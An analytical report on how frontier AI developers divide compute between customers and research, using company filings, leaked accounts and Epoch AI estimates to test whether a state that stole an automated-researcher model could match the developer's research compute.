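# How frontier AI developers divide compute between customers and research, and whether a state thief could gain from it

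## The claim that a thief could out-research a larger company, and how to test it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use their computer chips both to run finished models for customers and to do research towards better ones. The chips' capacity to do calculations is called "compute", and it is measured in chips, in the electrical power they draw, or in money spent. Because chips differ in strength, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard high-end chip of 2024) that would have the same capacity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

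A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own chips, outside the developer's control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists states among the actors who might try to steal weights, since the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. It reports no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, so everything below concerns a possible theft.

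Suppose a state steals a model that can do AI research. The company that built it (the developer) uses some of its chips to serve customers, and those chips do no research. The thief has no customers, so it can give nearly all its chips to research. The claim is that a thief with fewer chips in total could therefore use more chips for research than the developer, and that its AI would then improve faster.

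Parts of this argument have been published. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee says was written hastily, imagines an internal OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could run it at home, get the same speed-up and find it much easier to come from behind and take the lead. Banerjee also argues that a state such as Russia would have no customers, since it lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price and so would make no money by selling access. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the essay *Situational Awareness*, warns that the United States will give up its lead in AI unless it takes security seriously very soon.

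*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, explains export controls with an analogy that also helps the case that a thief could out-research a larger company. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it loses output and market reach. A thief who wants only the research doesn't need to reach the market.

Other work suggests that the developer with more compute would stay ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises the possibility that, once AI models can speed up research on chips and algorithms, the largest holders of compute will pull further ahead by running more automated workers, and more capable ones. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, includes a state stealing a model. China's national project runs the stolen model but progresses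 at half the American company's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's compute and the company has 20%.

A state may also not want a stolen model mainly for research. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, prepared for a US congressional commission, gives other motives: using it tactically in cyber operations, helping domestic industry, and damaging US markets and influence. Lohn thinks China appears to be in a different AI race from the American companies. A state that used a stolen model to win markets would soon need compute to serve its own customers.

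### What a developer does with its chips

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Serving here means inference for users outside the company, whether or not they pay. Developers also use a good deal of inference internally, to write training material and to help their own staff, so the familiar split between "training" and "inference" does not separate research from commerce.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, divides a leading company's compute into finer categories. The percentages below are for OpenAI in 2024, and Dean labels them a best guess.

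| Use | What the chips do | Dean's guess for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Run models for outside users | 33% |
| Training runs | Adjust a model's weights, first on large amounts of data and then on narrower tasks | 40% |
| Synthetic data | Run existing models to write and filter training material | 20% |
| Experiments | Try out new methods and designs, mostly at smaller scale | 4% |
| Internal AI agents | Run models that do research tasks for the staff | 1% |
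| Monitoring | Run cheap models that check other models' traffic | 2% |

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separates training from experiments differently, counting only the final run that produces a named model as training. By that definition, training took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research. Some of those experiments were rehearsals for the final run, called "derisking runs" in the industry and in Epoch AI's breakdown of the same year's spending. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%.

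The choice between these boundaries matters for estimating what it costs to train one model, but not for comparing a developer with a thief, because final runs, rehearsals, experiments, synthetic data and internal agents are all separate from serving. This report counts all compute that is not serving as *research compute*. A company's *research share* is its research compute divided by its total compute. Dean's guesses imply that OpenAI's research share in 2024 was 65%, if monitoring counts as serving, since almost all monitoring at that time was of customers' traffic.

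Developers can move chips between customers and research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company's description of its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and reports that customers want more of it than Anthropic has. During such a shortage, every chip given to customers is one taken from research, and the company can change the share it chooses to spend on research.

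### Why chips become the scarce input

AI research today needs skilled people as well as chips, so a state that caught up on chips could still lag for lack of good researchers. An *automated researcher*, an AI system that can do AI research with little or no human help, would remove that obstacle, because a thief who copied its weights would have the researcher too.

It would also make researchers plentiful. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought Research, thinks only "double digits" of top human researchers may be driving the biggest innovations now. A company could run thousands or millions of copies of an automated researcher. Each copy would need chips to run, and each experiment it designed would need more.

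*Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, describes a research workforce that grows by orders of magnitude while the stock of chips stays the same, so ideas accumulate faster than anyone can test them. In the group's model, a workforce 1,000 times as large, each member as productive as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times as fast. Dean applies the same reasoning to a company's compute budget. He keeps the chips that run AI researchers at about 6% of the total throughout 2027, because a larger share would add to an already abundant workforce and leave too few chips for its experiments.

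Those figures come from one group's model, and nobody has yet observed a research workforce of that kind. The broader conclusion does not depend much on them. If experiments matter less than the group supposes, the number of copies a company or state can run will limit research instead, and that number also depends on chips.

Stealing a model's weights does not ease the limit that compute puts on a thief's research. As Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a thief avoids the cost of training the model but still has to pay to run it, and running it at anything like the scale at which companies now use leading models would cost far more than training it did. The thief can use the model to do research, but how much depends on the chips the thief already has or can get.

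All this assumes a model that needs little help from human researchers. In *AI 2027*, even in June 2027, when AI does most of the work, removing the remaining human researchers would halve the company's research speed. A thief who stole such a model would depend heavily on its own staff, so a count of its chips would overstate its research capacity.

### The break-even test

If chips set the pace, the first thing to compare is research compute on the two sides. For either party:

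research compute = total compute × research share

The thief draws level when the two products are equal:

thief's total × thief's share = developer's total × developer's share

Dividing both sides by the developer's total and by the thief's share gives:

thief's total ÷ developer's total = developer's share ÷ thief's share

The quantity on the left is the *break-even ratio*, the thief's total compute as a fraction of the developer's when both have equal research compute. Its inverse is the *allocation gap*, the thief's research share divided by the developer's. If the allocation gap is 2, the thief devotes twice as large a share of its compute to research as the developer does, so it would break even with half the developer's chips.

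Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50% of them for research, which is roughly how Epoch AI believes OpenAI divided its compute in 2025. The thief has 40 units and uses 90% of them for research.

- Developer: 100 × 0.5 = 50 units of research compute.
- Thief: 40 × 0.9 = 36 units.

The thief devotes 1.8 times as large a share of its compute to research as the developer does, but it still has only 72% of the developer's research compute. To match that research compute, it would need about 0.56 times the developer's total compute (0.5 ÷ 0.9), or about 56 units.

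The result is sensitive to the developer's share. Keeping the thief as it is, with 40 units at 90%, and changing only how the developer divides its 100 units:

| Developer's research share | Allocation gap | Break-even ratio | Developer's research compute | Thief's research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.6 | 0.28 | 25 | 36 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.56 | 50 | 36 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.83 | 75 | 36 |

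The thief easily out-researches a developer that gives three quarters of its chips to customers. The two are even when the developer keeps 36% of its compute for research. A company that keeps most of its compute for research leaves a thief little room to get ahead, whatever its size.

The thief's research share cannot exceed 100%, so the break-even ratio cannot be lower than the developer's research share. A thief with 40% of the developer's chips therefore cannot match the research compute of a developer that puts more than 40% of its chips into research, even if the thief uses all of its own for research. An outsider can check this without knowing how the thief divides its chips, which is the number they are least likely to have.

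### Filling in the numbers

The test needs the total compute and research share of both the developer and the thief. Both totals must be in the same unit. Money is a poor unit because equal budgets can buy different amounts of compute. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without American export controls. H100-equivalents are better, but Dean bases them on how fast a chip calculates, which suits training, and switches to memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its own memory) when estimating how many AI researchers a fleet can run. H100-equivalents would therefore overstate the strength of a thief whose chips have low memory bandwidth.

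Compute shares raise a smaller problem, because most of the evidence on them is in dollars. Denain and Wu caution that chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A dollar spent on experiments may therefore buy less calculation. If the thief's chips idle as often as the developer's, the effect cancels out.

The claim compares a state with one company, which is a much closer contest than one between two countries. AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, but Google, probably the American company with the most, also had only about 15%. Not all of a country's chips are free for a national project, since many already run recommendation systems and other services. An analyst can therefore count every chip in the country and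 use a lower research share, or count only the project's chips and use a share near 100%. It is easy to mix the two methods by multiplying the whole country's chips by the project's share, which makes the thief look much stronger than it is.

The company's compute is better documented than the thief's, but it is still uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. A thief with 800,000 would have 0.64 times OpenAI's compute at the low end, which is above the example's break-even ratio of 0.56, and 0.37 times at the high end, which is well below it.

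The test so far leaves out three things. First, twice the research compute may bring much less than twice the progress, which would narrow the thief's deficit in the example without reversing it. Second, the developer may have a head start. The thief gets the model as it stood on the day of the theft, and if the developer has made progress since then, equal research compute only keeps the gap constant. Third, all four inputs change over time, and the developer can choose to change some of them. In the example, a developer that cut off every customer would have 100 units of research compute against the thief's 36.

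## Estimating the developer's research share from public accounts

Companies that sell access to AI models rarely publish how they divide their compute, but investors expect them to account for their costs. An outsider who knows a developer's total compute spending and how much of it went to serving customers can subtract the second from the first and treat the rest as research. Two developers' accounts have become public in enough detail to try this. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must submit before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked.

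### The subtraction

1. Start with total compute expense. Research cannot have cost more than this, so the figure is an upper bound. Anthropic reports a line called "compute and infrastructure" that covers all its workloads. Some of the infrastructure may be storage and ordinary servers, in which case the line overstates what the company spent on AI chips.
2. Subtract cost of revenue, the accounting line for the direct cost of supplying customers. For an AI developer this is mostly inference for people who pay. What remains still contains the serving of free users, so it is still an upper bound on research, provided that cost of revenue is nearly all compute. If the company also puts customer support or payment fees in that line, the subtraction removes money that never paid for chips.
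3. Subtract the serving of free users. Developers seldom publish this number, and they may book it under sales and marketing, since free access brings in paying customers. The cautious course is to subtract the most that the sales and marketing line could contain. That gives a lower bound on research, because both deductions are then as large as they can be.
4. Divide by total compute expense to get the research share.

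The remainder should also be smaller than the research and development line, where companies book research compute together with researchers' pay. If it is larger, the analyst has misread something.

The compute left after the subtraction includes idle capacity and staff use of the company's models for office work, which are not research in the everyday sense. Research compute as defined earlier includes both, and a thief's project would have similar overheads, so the remainder is the right quantity for the break-even test.

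Anyone worried that a thief could overtake should look at the lower bound first, since it gives the lowest break-even ratio.

### Anthropic

Tom's Hardware did the subtraction for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The upper bounds and most of the percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
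| Minus cost of revenue | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Research and internal use, upper bound | $1.31bn (56%) | $6.57bn (73%) |
| Minus free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Research and internal use, lower bound | $1.20bn (52%) | $5.93bn (66%) |

Paying customers took at most 44% of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Spending on serving them grew 2.3-fold, while spending on research and internal use grew about fivefold. Customers' share fell even though revenue grew 14-fold in the same period. Tom's Hardware suggests that greater efficiency explains only part of the fall, and that a chip shortage also limited how much compute went to customers. If so, Anthropic's research share in early 2026 was partly the result of a decision to turn customers away.

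The ceiling on free access is the weakest number in the table, because it is an estimate that Tom's Hardware does not explain. Other accounts of the filing provide a check. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), sales, marketing and partnership costs came to $120m in the first half of 2025, almost exactly the ceiling Tom's Hardware uses for that period. If Anthropic books the cost of free users there, it cannot have exceeded that total. In the first half of 2026 the same costs reached $3.2bn, mostly because fees to partners, such as the cloud companies that resell Claude, rose by $2.7bn. That leaves about $0.5bn for everything else, including advertising, sales staff and any free access. Tom's Hardware's ceiling of $0.64bn is slightly higher, which makes the lower bound on research more cautious. Using $0.5bn instead would put that bound at about 68%.

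The true research share could be below the 66% bound if Anthropic books some of the cost of free access under research and development.

The remainder, $5.9bn to $6.6bn for research compute, is consistent with the rest of the accounts. Revenue of $16.29bn and an operating loss of $0.69bn imply total operating costs of about $17bn. Subtracting cost of revenue and sales expenses leaves about $11.4bn for research, development and administration. That would cover the research compute and leave about $5bn for pay and other costs. This check would reveal only a large error.

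Epoch AI's own estimate for 2025 is $4.1bn for research and $2.7bn for inference, a research share of 60%. The $6.8bn total agrees well with the filing. Anthropic spent $4.38bn on compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile on an investment research site, which leaves $2.4bn for the last three. That is between the roughly $2.0bn spent in the third quarter of 2025 and the $3.4bn spent in the first quarter of 2026.

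The two methods also give consistent estimates of the research share. If the subtraction estimate of 52–56% for the first half of 2025 is right, Epoch AI's annual figure implies roughly 63–65% for the second half, which fits a rise to 66–73% in early 2026. This agreement doesn't prove either method right, but they share few assumptions, and a gross error in either would probably have broken the upward trend.

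#### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic amended its filing on November 2 to add results for July to September. The cover of the amendment, *S-1/A-1*, carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy of the prospectus. The new interim statements are also unaudited (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86bn in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives the nine-month total as $18.81bn, more than half of the company's operating costs. About $5.0bn of the quarter's spending went to short-term capacity, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than its capacity under multi-year contracts.

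Sacra's figures for the quarter do not include cost of revenue, and Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute does not establish a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers). An outsider using those figures therefore has to assume a cost of serving customers, and the estimated research share depends heavily on that assumption.

- Suppose serving paying customers cost the same fraction of revenue as in the first half, about 15%. On revenue of $16.96bn that is $2.5bn, a quarter of the compute bill, and at most 75% went to research. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600m between the two quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Allowing for them lowers the result by only a percentage point.
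- Suppose instead that customers used all the short-term capacity. Serving then cost at least $5.0bn, and at most 49% went to research.

In the second case, serving would have cost at least 29% of revenue, about double the first-half rate. That is possible, since Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has already contracted. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company expects to use more of this capacity in the near term. But Anthropic's chips are in a shared pool, where extra chips for customers free other chips for research, so the stated purpose of a purchase is weak evidence of which side gained. The first half of 2026 is the most recent period with a measured split, and the third-quarter figures show how quickly the split could have changed since then.

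### OpenAI

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7bn on compute in 2024, about $5bn (71%) of it on research. Dean's guess for that year implied a similar share, 65%.

Epoch AI believes that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving, but the company's leaked accounts suggest a larger share for research. The writer Ed Zitron first reported the accounts. In the newsletter series *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors says that the Financial Times verified them, but still treats them as reported figures because OpenAI has not filed them publicly.

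OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07bn and its costs were $34bn, including $7.5bn in cost of revenue and $19.18bn in research and development. The research and development figure includes staff, and $10.59bn of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The reported figures include no total for compute, so an analyst can't use the subtraction used for Anthropic, but can build up an estimate of the split from the payments to Microsoft.

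If the $10.59bn was all research compute and the $7.5bn cost of revenue was all spent on serving customers, research took 59% of compute spending. That probably understates research's share, because cost of revenue is not all compute. About 81% of it, or roughly $6.1bn, went to Microsoft. Counting only payments to Microsoft for both research and serving, research took 64%. Compute from other suppliers, included in the remaining $8.59bn of research and development spending, would also raise the share, unless those suppliers provided as much compute for serving.

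The split could be even only if some of what looks like research in the accounts were something else, or if the total left out some serving. The obvious candidate is the cost of serving free users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, and the chips that serve non-subscribers cost money too.

The amount of missing serving cost needed for an even split between research and serving depends on where OpenAI books the cost of free users. If that cost is in research and development, moving $1.5bn of the $10.59bn to serving would be enough. If it is in sales and marketing or administration, it would have to be about $3.1bn, because it would add to total compute and leave research unchanged. Those lines together came to about $7.3bn, so they could include a cost that large.

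The payments to Microsoft make the second possibility less likely. capefearadvisors notes that Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's total costs. The $10.59bn it received under research and development and the $6.1bn under cost of revenue already make up 49% of the total. Hardly any of the payments to Microsoft can therefore have been booked under other lines, so any free-user serving booked under marketing would have to run on somebody else's chips.

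Price could also explain the difference, because Epoch AI's even split is of compute and the accounts are in dollars. On the more cautious reading of the accounts, research compute cost 1.4 times as much as serving ($10.59bn against $7.5bn). If research chips cost 1.4 times as much per hour as serving chips, an even division of chip time would produce that ratio. A developer might well pay such a premium for new chips in the large, closely connected clusters that training needs, and serve customers on older ones. There's no public evidence on whether OpenAI did.

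Auditors checked OpenAI's accounts, but the accounts classify spending by business purpose, not by what the chips did. Epoch AI's figure is an estimate of how the chips were used, but it rests on less direct evidence. A range of 50% to 64% for 2025 covers both sources. Even 64% is below Epoch AI's 71% for 2024, so OpenAI's research share seems to have fallen as Anthropic's began to rise.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

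The break-even test uses the share of computing capacity that the developer devotes to research, which has to be estimated from accounts that record money. For a thief that uses 90% of its chips for research, every error of ten percentage points in the developer's research share changes the break-even ratio by 0.11. Several features of the accounts can cause errors that large.

#### Prices differ

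Anthropic's third quarter is the clearest case. If short-term capacity cost one and a half times as much as contracted capacity, the $5.0bn would have bought only as many chips as $3.3bn under contract, so 51% of the money would have bought 41% of the chips. If the company charged all of the $5.0bn to serving, the research share would appear to be 49% in the accounts when it was actually 59%. At twice the contract price, the true research share would be 66%.

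None of this happens if Anthropic spreads its average cost evenly over every use, because each activity's share of the cost then equals its share of chip time. Tom's Hardware found no disclosure of how the company assigns compute cost to research and serving, so an outsider can't tell whether it does this. Anthropic also uses a mix of Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and publishes no breakdown by type. If customers mostly use one type and researchers another, a dollar buys a different amount of computation in each activity.

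#### Chips sit idle at different rates

Experiments often leave chips idle, while serving customers during a compute shortage probably keeps them busy. If research takes 66% of compute spending, but its chips do only three quarters as much work per hour as those serving customers, research accounts for 59% of the actual computation.

The 66% figure is still the better one for the break-even test, unless one side keeps its chips much busier than the other.

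The subtraction also counts newly delivered chips as research while they are still idle, because Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available to it. A company whose fleet is growing fast will show a higher research share for this reason alone.

#### Someone else may be paying for the chips

Customers can buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times reports that these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. That is about $7.8bn. Partner fees were at least $2.7bn, equivalent to a third of that amount, which is high for handling sales.

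If part of the fee pays for chips on which the cloud company runs Claude, Anthropic's compute line leaves out some serving compute. If the whole $2.7bn went on chips, total compute spending in the first half would be $11.65bn, and the lower bound on research would fall from 66% to 51%. The press describes the fee as a reseller's cut, which suggests that the true correction is much smaller, and possibly zero. The correction matters because it would help the thief.

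#### The split moves within the period

Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold each year and OpenAI's about threefold. At a fourfold rate, spending doubles every six months, so a six-month average mostly reflects the last few months and can hide large swings.

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times its compute expense, which implies that it spent about $5.6bn on compute that quarter and $3.4bn the quarter before. If serving costs rose in proportion to revenue, research accounted for at most about 80% of compute spending in the first quarter and 70% in the second. The published half-year accounts show only the average upper bound, 73%.

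#### A training cost is not a research budget

Press reports often give the cost of training a particular model, but that figure can be far below what the developer spends on research compute. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Counting only the final training runs would put OpenAI's research share at about 7% of its total compute. The break-even test would then suggest that a thief with 8% as many chips as OpenAI could match its research. With Epoch AI's figure of 71%, the thief would need 79% as many.

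### Developers that publish no split

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not publish how they divide compute between research and serving, and estimating the split by subtracting cost of revenue is much harder for them. Google and Meta also use their chips for search, advertising and recommendations. Their cost of revenue includes all of that, so subtracting it would reveal little about AI models. These companies also own many of their chips and spread the purchase price over several years of depreciation, so their compute expense for a year is not comparable with that of a company that rents.

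Google and xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, rent some of their chips to Anthropic. Chips that run Claude belong in Anthropic's total, and counting them for their owner as well would overstate the owner's strength in research.

The cost of a developer's final training runs gives a rough estimate of its research compute. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute. If the same holds elsewhere, a developer that spent $1bn on final runs in a year would have spent between $4.4bn and $10.4bn on research compute. This range is too wide to say whether a thief would break even, and it rests on three companies, two of them far smaller than Google. The alternative is to assume the 50% to 73% research share measured at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025, but there is no evidence that a company with a large search or advertising business divides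 its compute in the same way.

Direct measurement would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how AI developers allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own measures. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators enough access to its systems and data to monitor them. If other developers did the same, analysts could compare shares of chip time instead of inferring them from the accounts.

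The table gives the estimates that public evidence supports so far. The last column shows the break-even ratio for a thief that puts 90% of its compute into research. A low number means a thief with few chips could match the developer's research compute.

| Developer and period | Total compute expense | Research share | What kind of figure | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7bn | 71% | Epoch AI's estimate | 0.79 |
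| OpenAI, 2025 | No total reported | About 50% | Epoch AI's judgement | 0.56 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | At least $16.7bn, paid to Microsoft | 59–64% | Built up from leaked accounts; too high if research and development includes free users | 0.65–0.71 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33bn | 52–56% | Lower and upper bounds from the S-1 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $6.8bn | 60% | Epoch AI's estimate | 0.67 |
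| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn | 66–73% | Lower and upper bounds from the S-1 | 0.74–0.82 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.86bn | At most 49% or at most 75% | Two assumptions about who used the short-term capacity | At most 0.55 or at most 0.83 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not separately reported | Unknown | No published split | Unknown |

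## Projecting the research share to the time when AI does the research

The accounts cover 2024 to 2026, but the break-even test depends on the developer's research share when a thief steals an automated researcher, and nobody has built one yet. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The share can change a lot before then. Anthropic's rose from 52–56% to 66–73% in the year to early 2026, and by the third quarter it could have been back below 50%.

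The direction depends on how fast customers' use grows compared with the developer's capacity:

next year's serving share = this year's serving share × growth in customers' use ÷ growth in capacity

Capacity here means the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that all the developer's chips together could produce with a given model. It grows when the developer gets more chips or when each chip produces more tokens.

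### Customers' demand for tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could supply. It starts with Nvidia's 3.4 million newest data centre chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and calculates how fast they could run Kimi K2.6, a large model with public weights. A chip first reads the whole input at once, limited by its calculating speed. It then writes the answer one token at a time, limited by memory speed because it must fetch the model and the text so far from memory for every token. Epoch AI tuned the result against 111 test runs of a nearly identical model.

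The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if every request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if every request contained 128,000. AI agents have long inputs because they work through a task in many steps and keep re-reading the history of what they have done. An ordinary request has about 6,000 tokens of input and an agent's coding request about 25,000, while long coding sessions reach several hundred thousand. A customer who switches from a chatbot to an agent can therefore use many times more compute for each token of output.

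Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The demand figure comes from Google's reported token counts and an outside estimate for all providers. Both mix small, cheap models with large ones, so demand for the most expensive models could be growing at a quite different rate.

Newer chips are better suited to running AI agents. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before. The largest developers also add computing power faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and expects about the same for OpenAI and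 Anthropic in 2026. At both rates, a developer could serve about seven times as much agentic work after a year.

The table applies the formula to a developer that starts with 30% of its compute serving customers, roughly Anthropic's share in early 2026, and whose usage then rises tenfold.

| Growth in capacity over the year | Serving share afterwards | Research share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold (the world, all requests) | 88% | 12% |
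| 4.6-fold (the world, agentic requests) | 65% | 35% |
| 7-fold (a developer whose own fleet grows fourfold) | 43% | 57% |

Even in the last row, which is the most relevant to a leading developer, the research share falls by 13 percentage points in a year. But a developer does not have to meet all the demand. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of large models and push everyday users to smaller ones, and Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that leaving some demand unmet works, since its revenue grew far faster than its spending on serving paying customers.

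Cheaper serving also attracts more customers, because a more efficient model can do jobs that were too expensive before. Some of the chips it frees therefore go back to serving, so efficiency shifts less compute to research than the formula implies.

### Pressure for profit

A developer that must show a profit can raise prices or cut costs, and research compute is the largest cost it could cut without turning customers away. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.69bn on revenue of $16.29bn. If it had cut research compute just enough to break even on the same revenue, its research share would have been 63–71% instead of 66–73%.

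To make an operating profit of 20% of revenue, a company would have had to cut about $3.9bn, which would have left its research share at 40–52%. Investors in a listed company might well ask for that profit, though perhaps not soon, since they have so far paid for growth. Deep cuts would also eventually reduce revenue, because customers who pay for the best model leave when a rival has a better one.

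### Why a developer might move chips to research

Once chips rather than researchers are scarce, each chip is worth more to a developer's own research. OpenAI already says that compute limits progress and that this limit may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It reports that the number of experiments per researcher running them reached a record in August 2026, though its stock of chips had also grown.

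OpenAI also provides a rare example of what a developer does with chips that it can't use as planned. On August 7 it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments. The following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while other models' compute rose by 17.2%, enough to replace about 85% of the loss. The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its score. Still, most of the chips went to other research at a time when customers wanted more tokens.

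An automated researcher would be valuable to customers too. Drug companies, chip designers and rival AI developers might pay a great deal to use one. The research share would rise only if the developer valued its own research above what those customers would pay, or if it declined to sell the model at all.

So far there are only small signs of developers keeping models to themselves. Willison (2026) notes a steep rise in OpenAI researchers' spending on agents in late July, and his best guess is that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it several weeks before customers did. Holding a model back for a few weeks frees few chips, since customers keep using the older models.

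### Should a developer spend equally on training and inference?

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued in 2024 that a developer should spend similar amounts on training models and on running them. If that is right, the split has a natural resting point. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer can reach the same quality of answer in more than one way. It can train a small model for longer, which costs more at the start and makes every answer cheaper. Or it can save on training and let the model do more work on each answer.
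2. Suppose the exchange is proportional, so that three times the training compute cuts the inference compute for the same service to a third, and a third of the training compute triples it.
3. A developer that spends $90 on training and $10 on inference can then cut training to $30. Inference rises to $30, and the total falls from $100 to $60 with no change for customers.
4. If it cuts training again, to $10, inference rises to $90 and the total is back at $100. The cheapest point is where the two are equal.

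The result depends on the second step. If training spending T and inference spending I give the same service whenever T^a × I^b is the same, the cheapest mix has T ÷ I = a ÷ b. For example, if a tenfold increase in training spending cut the inference spending needed for the same service only about threefold, the developer should spend about half as much on training as on inference. The rate at which training can replace inference probably changes as methods change. A developer that finds a good way to improve answers by letting models think longer should shift spending towards inference.

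The accounts don't seem to fit if "training" means all research compute. OpenAI spent about 2.5 times as much on research compute as on inference in 2024, and Anthropic about two to three times as much in the first half of 2026. If "training" means only the final training runs, the mismatch is in the other direction, because OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about a quarter of what it spent on inference. Neither definition is quite right, since most experiments never reach a customer but some lead to methods that make the next model cheaper to run.

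Timing explains a good deal of the gap. A developer pays for research before it can serve the resulting model, so a growing company's research spending should be compared with its later serving costs. Subtracting Anthropic's research compute for the first half of 2025 from Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year leaves $2.8–2.9bn for the second half. Anthropic spent about as much on serving over the next six months, $2.4–3.0bn. The same comparison six months earlier gives $1.2–1.3bn of research followed by about $1.6–1.7bn of serving. These are only two comparisons, they mix a company filing with an outside estimate, and they assume that research spending leads serving costs by six months.

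If the pattern holds, a high research share results partly from fast growth. A developer whose serving costs grow fourfold a year, and which spends as much on research each half-year as it spends on serving in the next, would have a research share of 67%. The share would be 63% with threefold growth and 50% with no growth.

Compute growth at the leading companies will probably slow at some point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. This slowdown would change the research share only a little if the industry's compute kept tripling each year, and more if spending on data centres levelled off.

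The argument also sets a rough minimum for the research share once AI does the research. A developer that spent half its money on training and half on inference would have a research share above 50%, because the inference that runs its automated researchers also counts as research. The share could be lower only if the exchange rate strongly favoured inference, or if the developer wanted profit now and was willing to fall behind later.

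### The AI 2027 forecast

In the compute forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025, Dean projected that customers would get a shrinking share of a leading company's chips as AI took over its research, the opposite of what the demand figures above suggest. Dean used OpenAI as the example. The last column describes a company in a race.

| Use | 2025 | 2026 | Jan–Mar 2027 | Jul–Sep 2027 | Oct–Dec 2027 |
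|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 30% | 28% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 5% | 6% | 14% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
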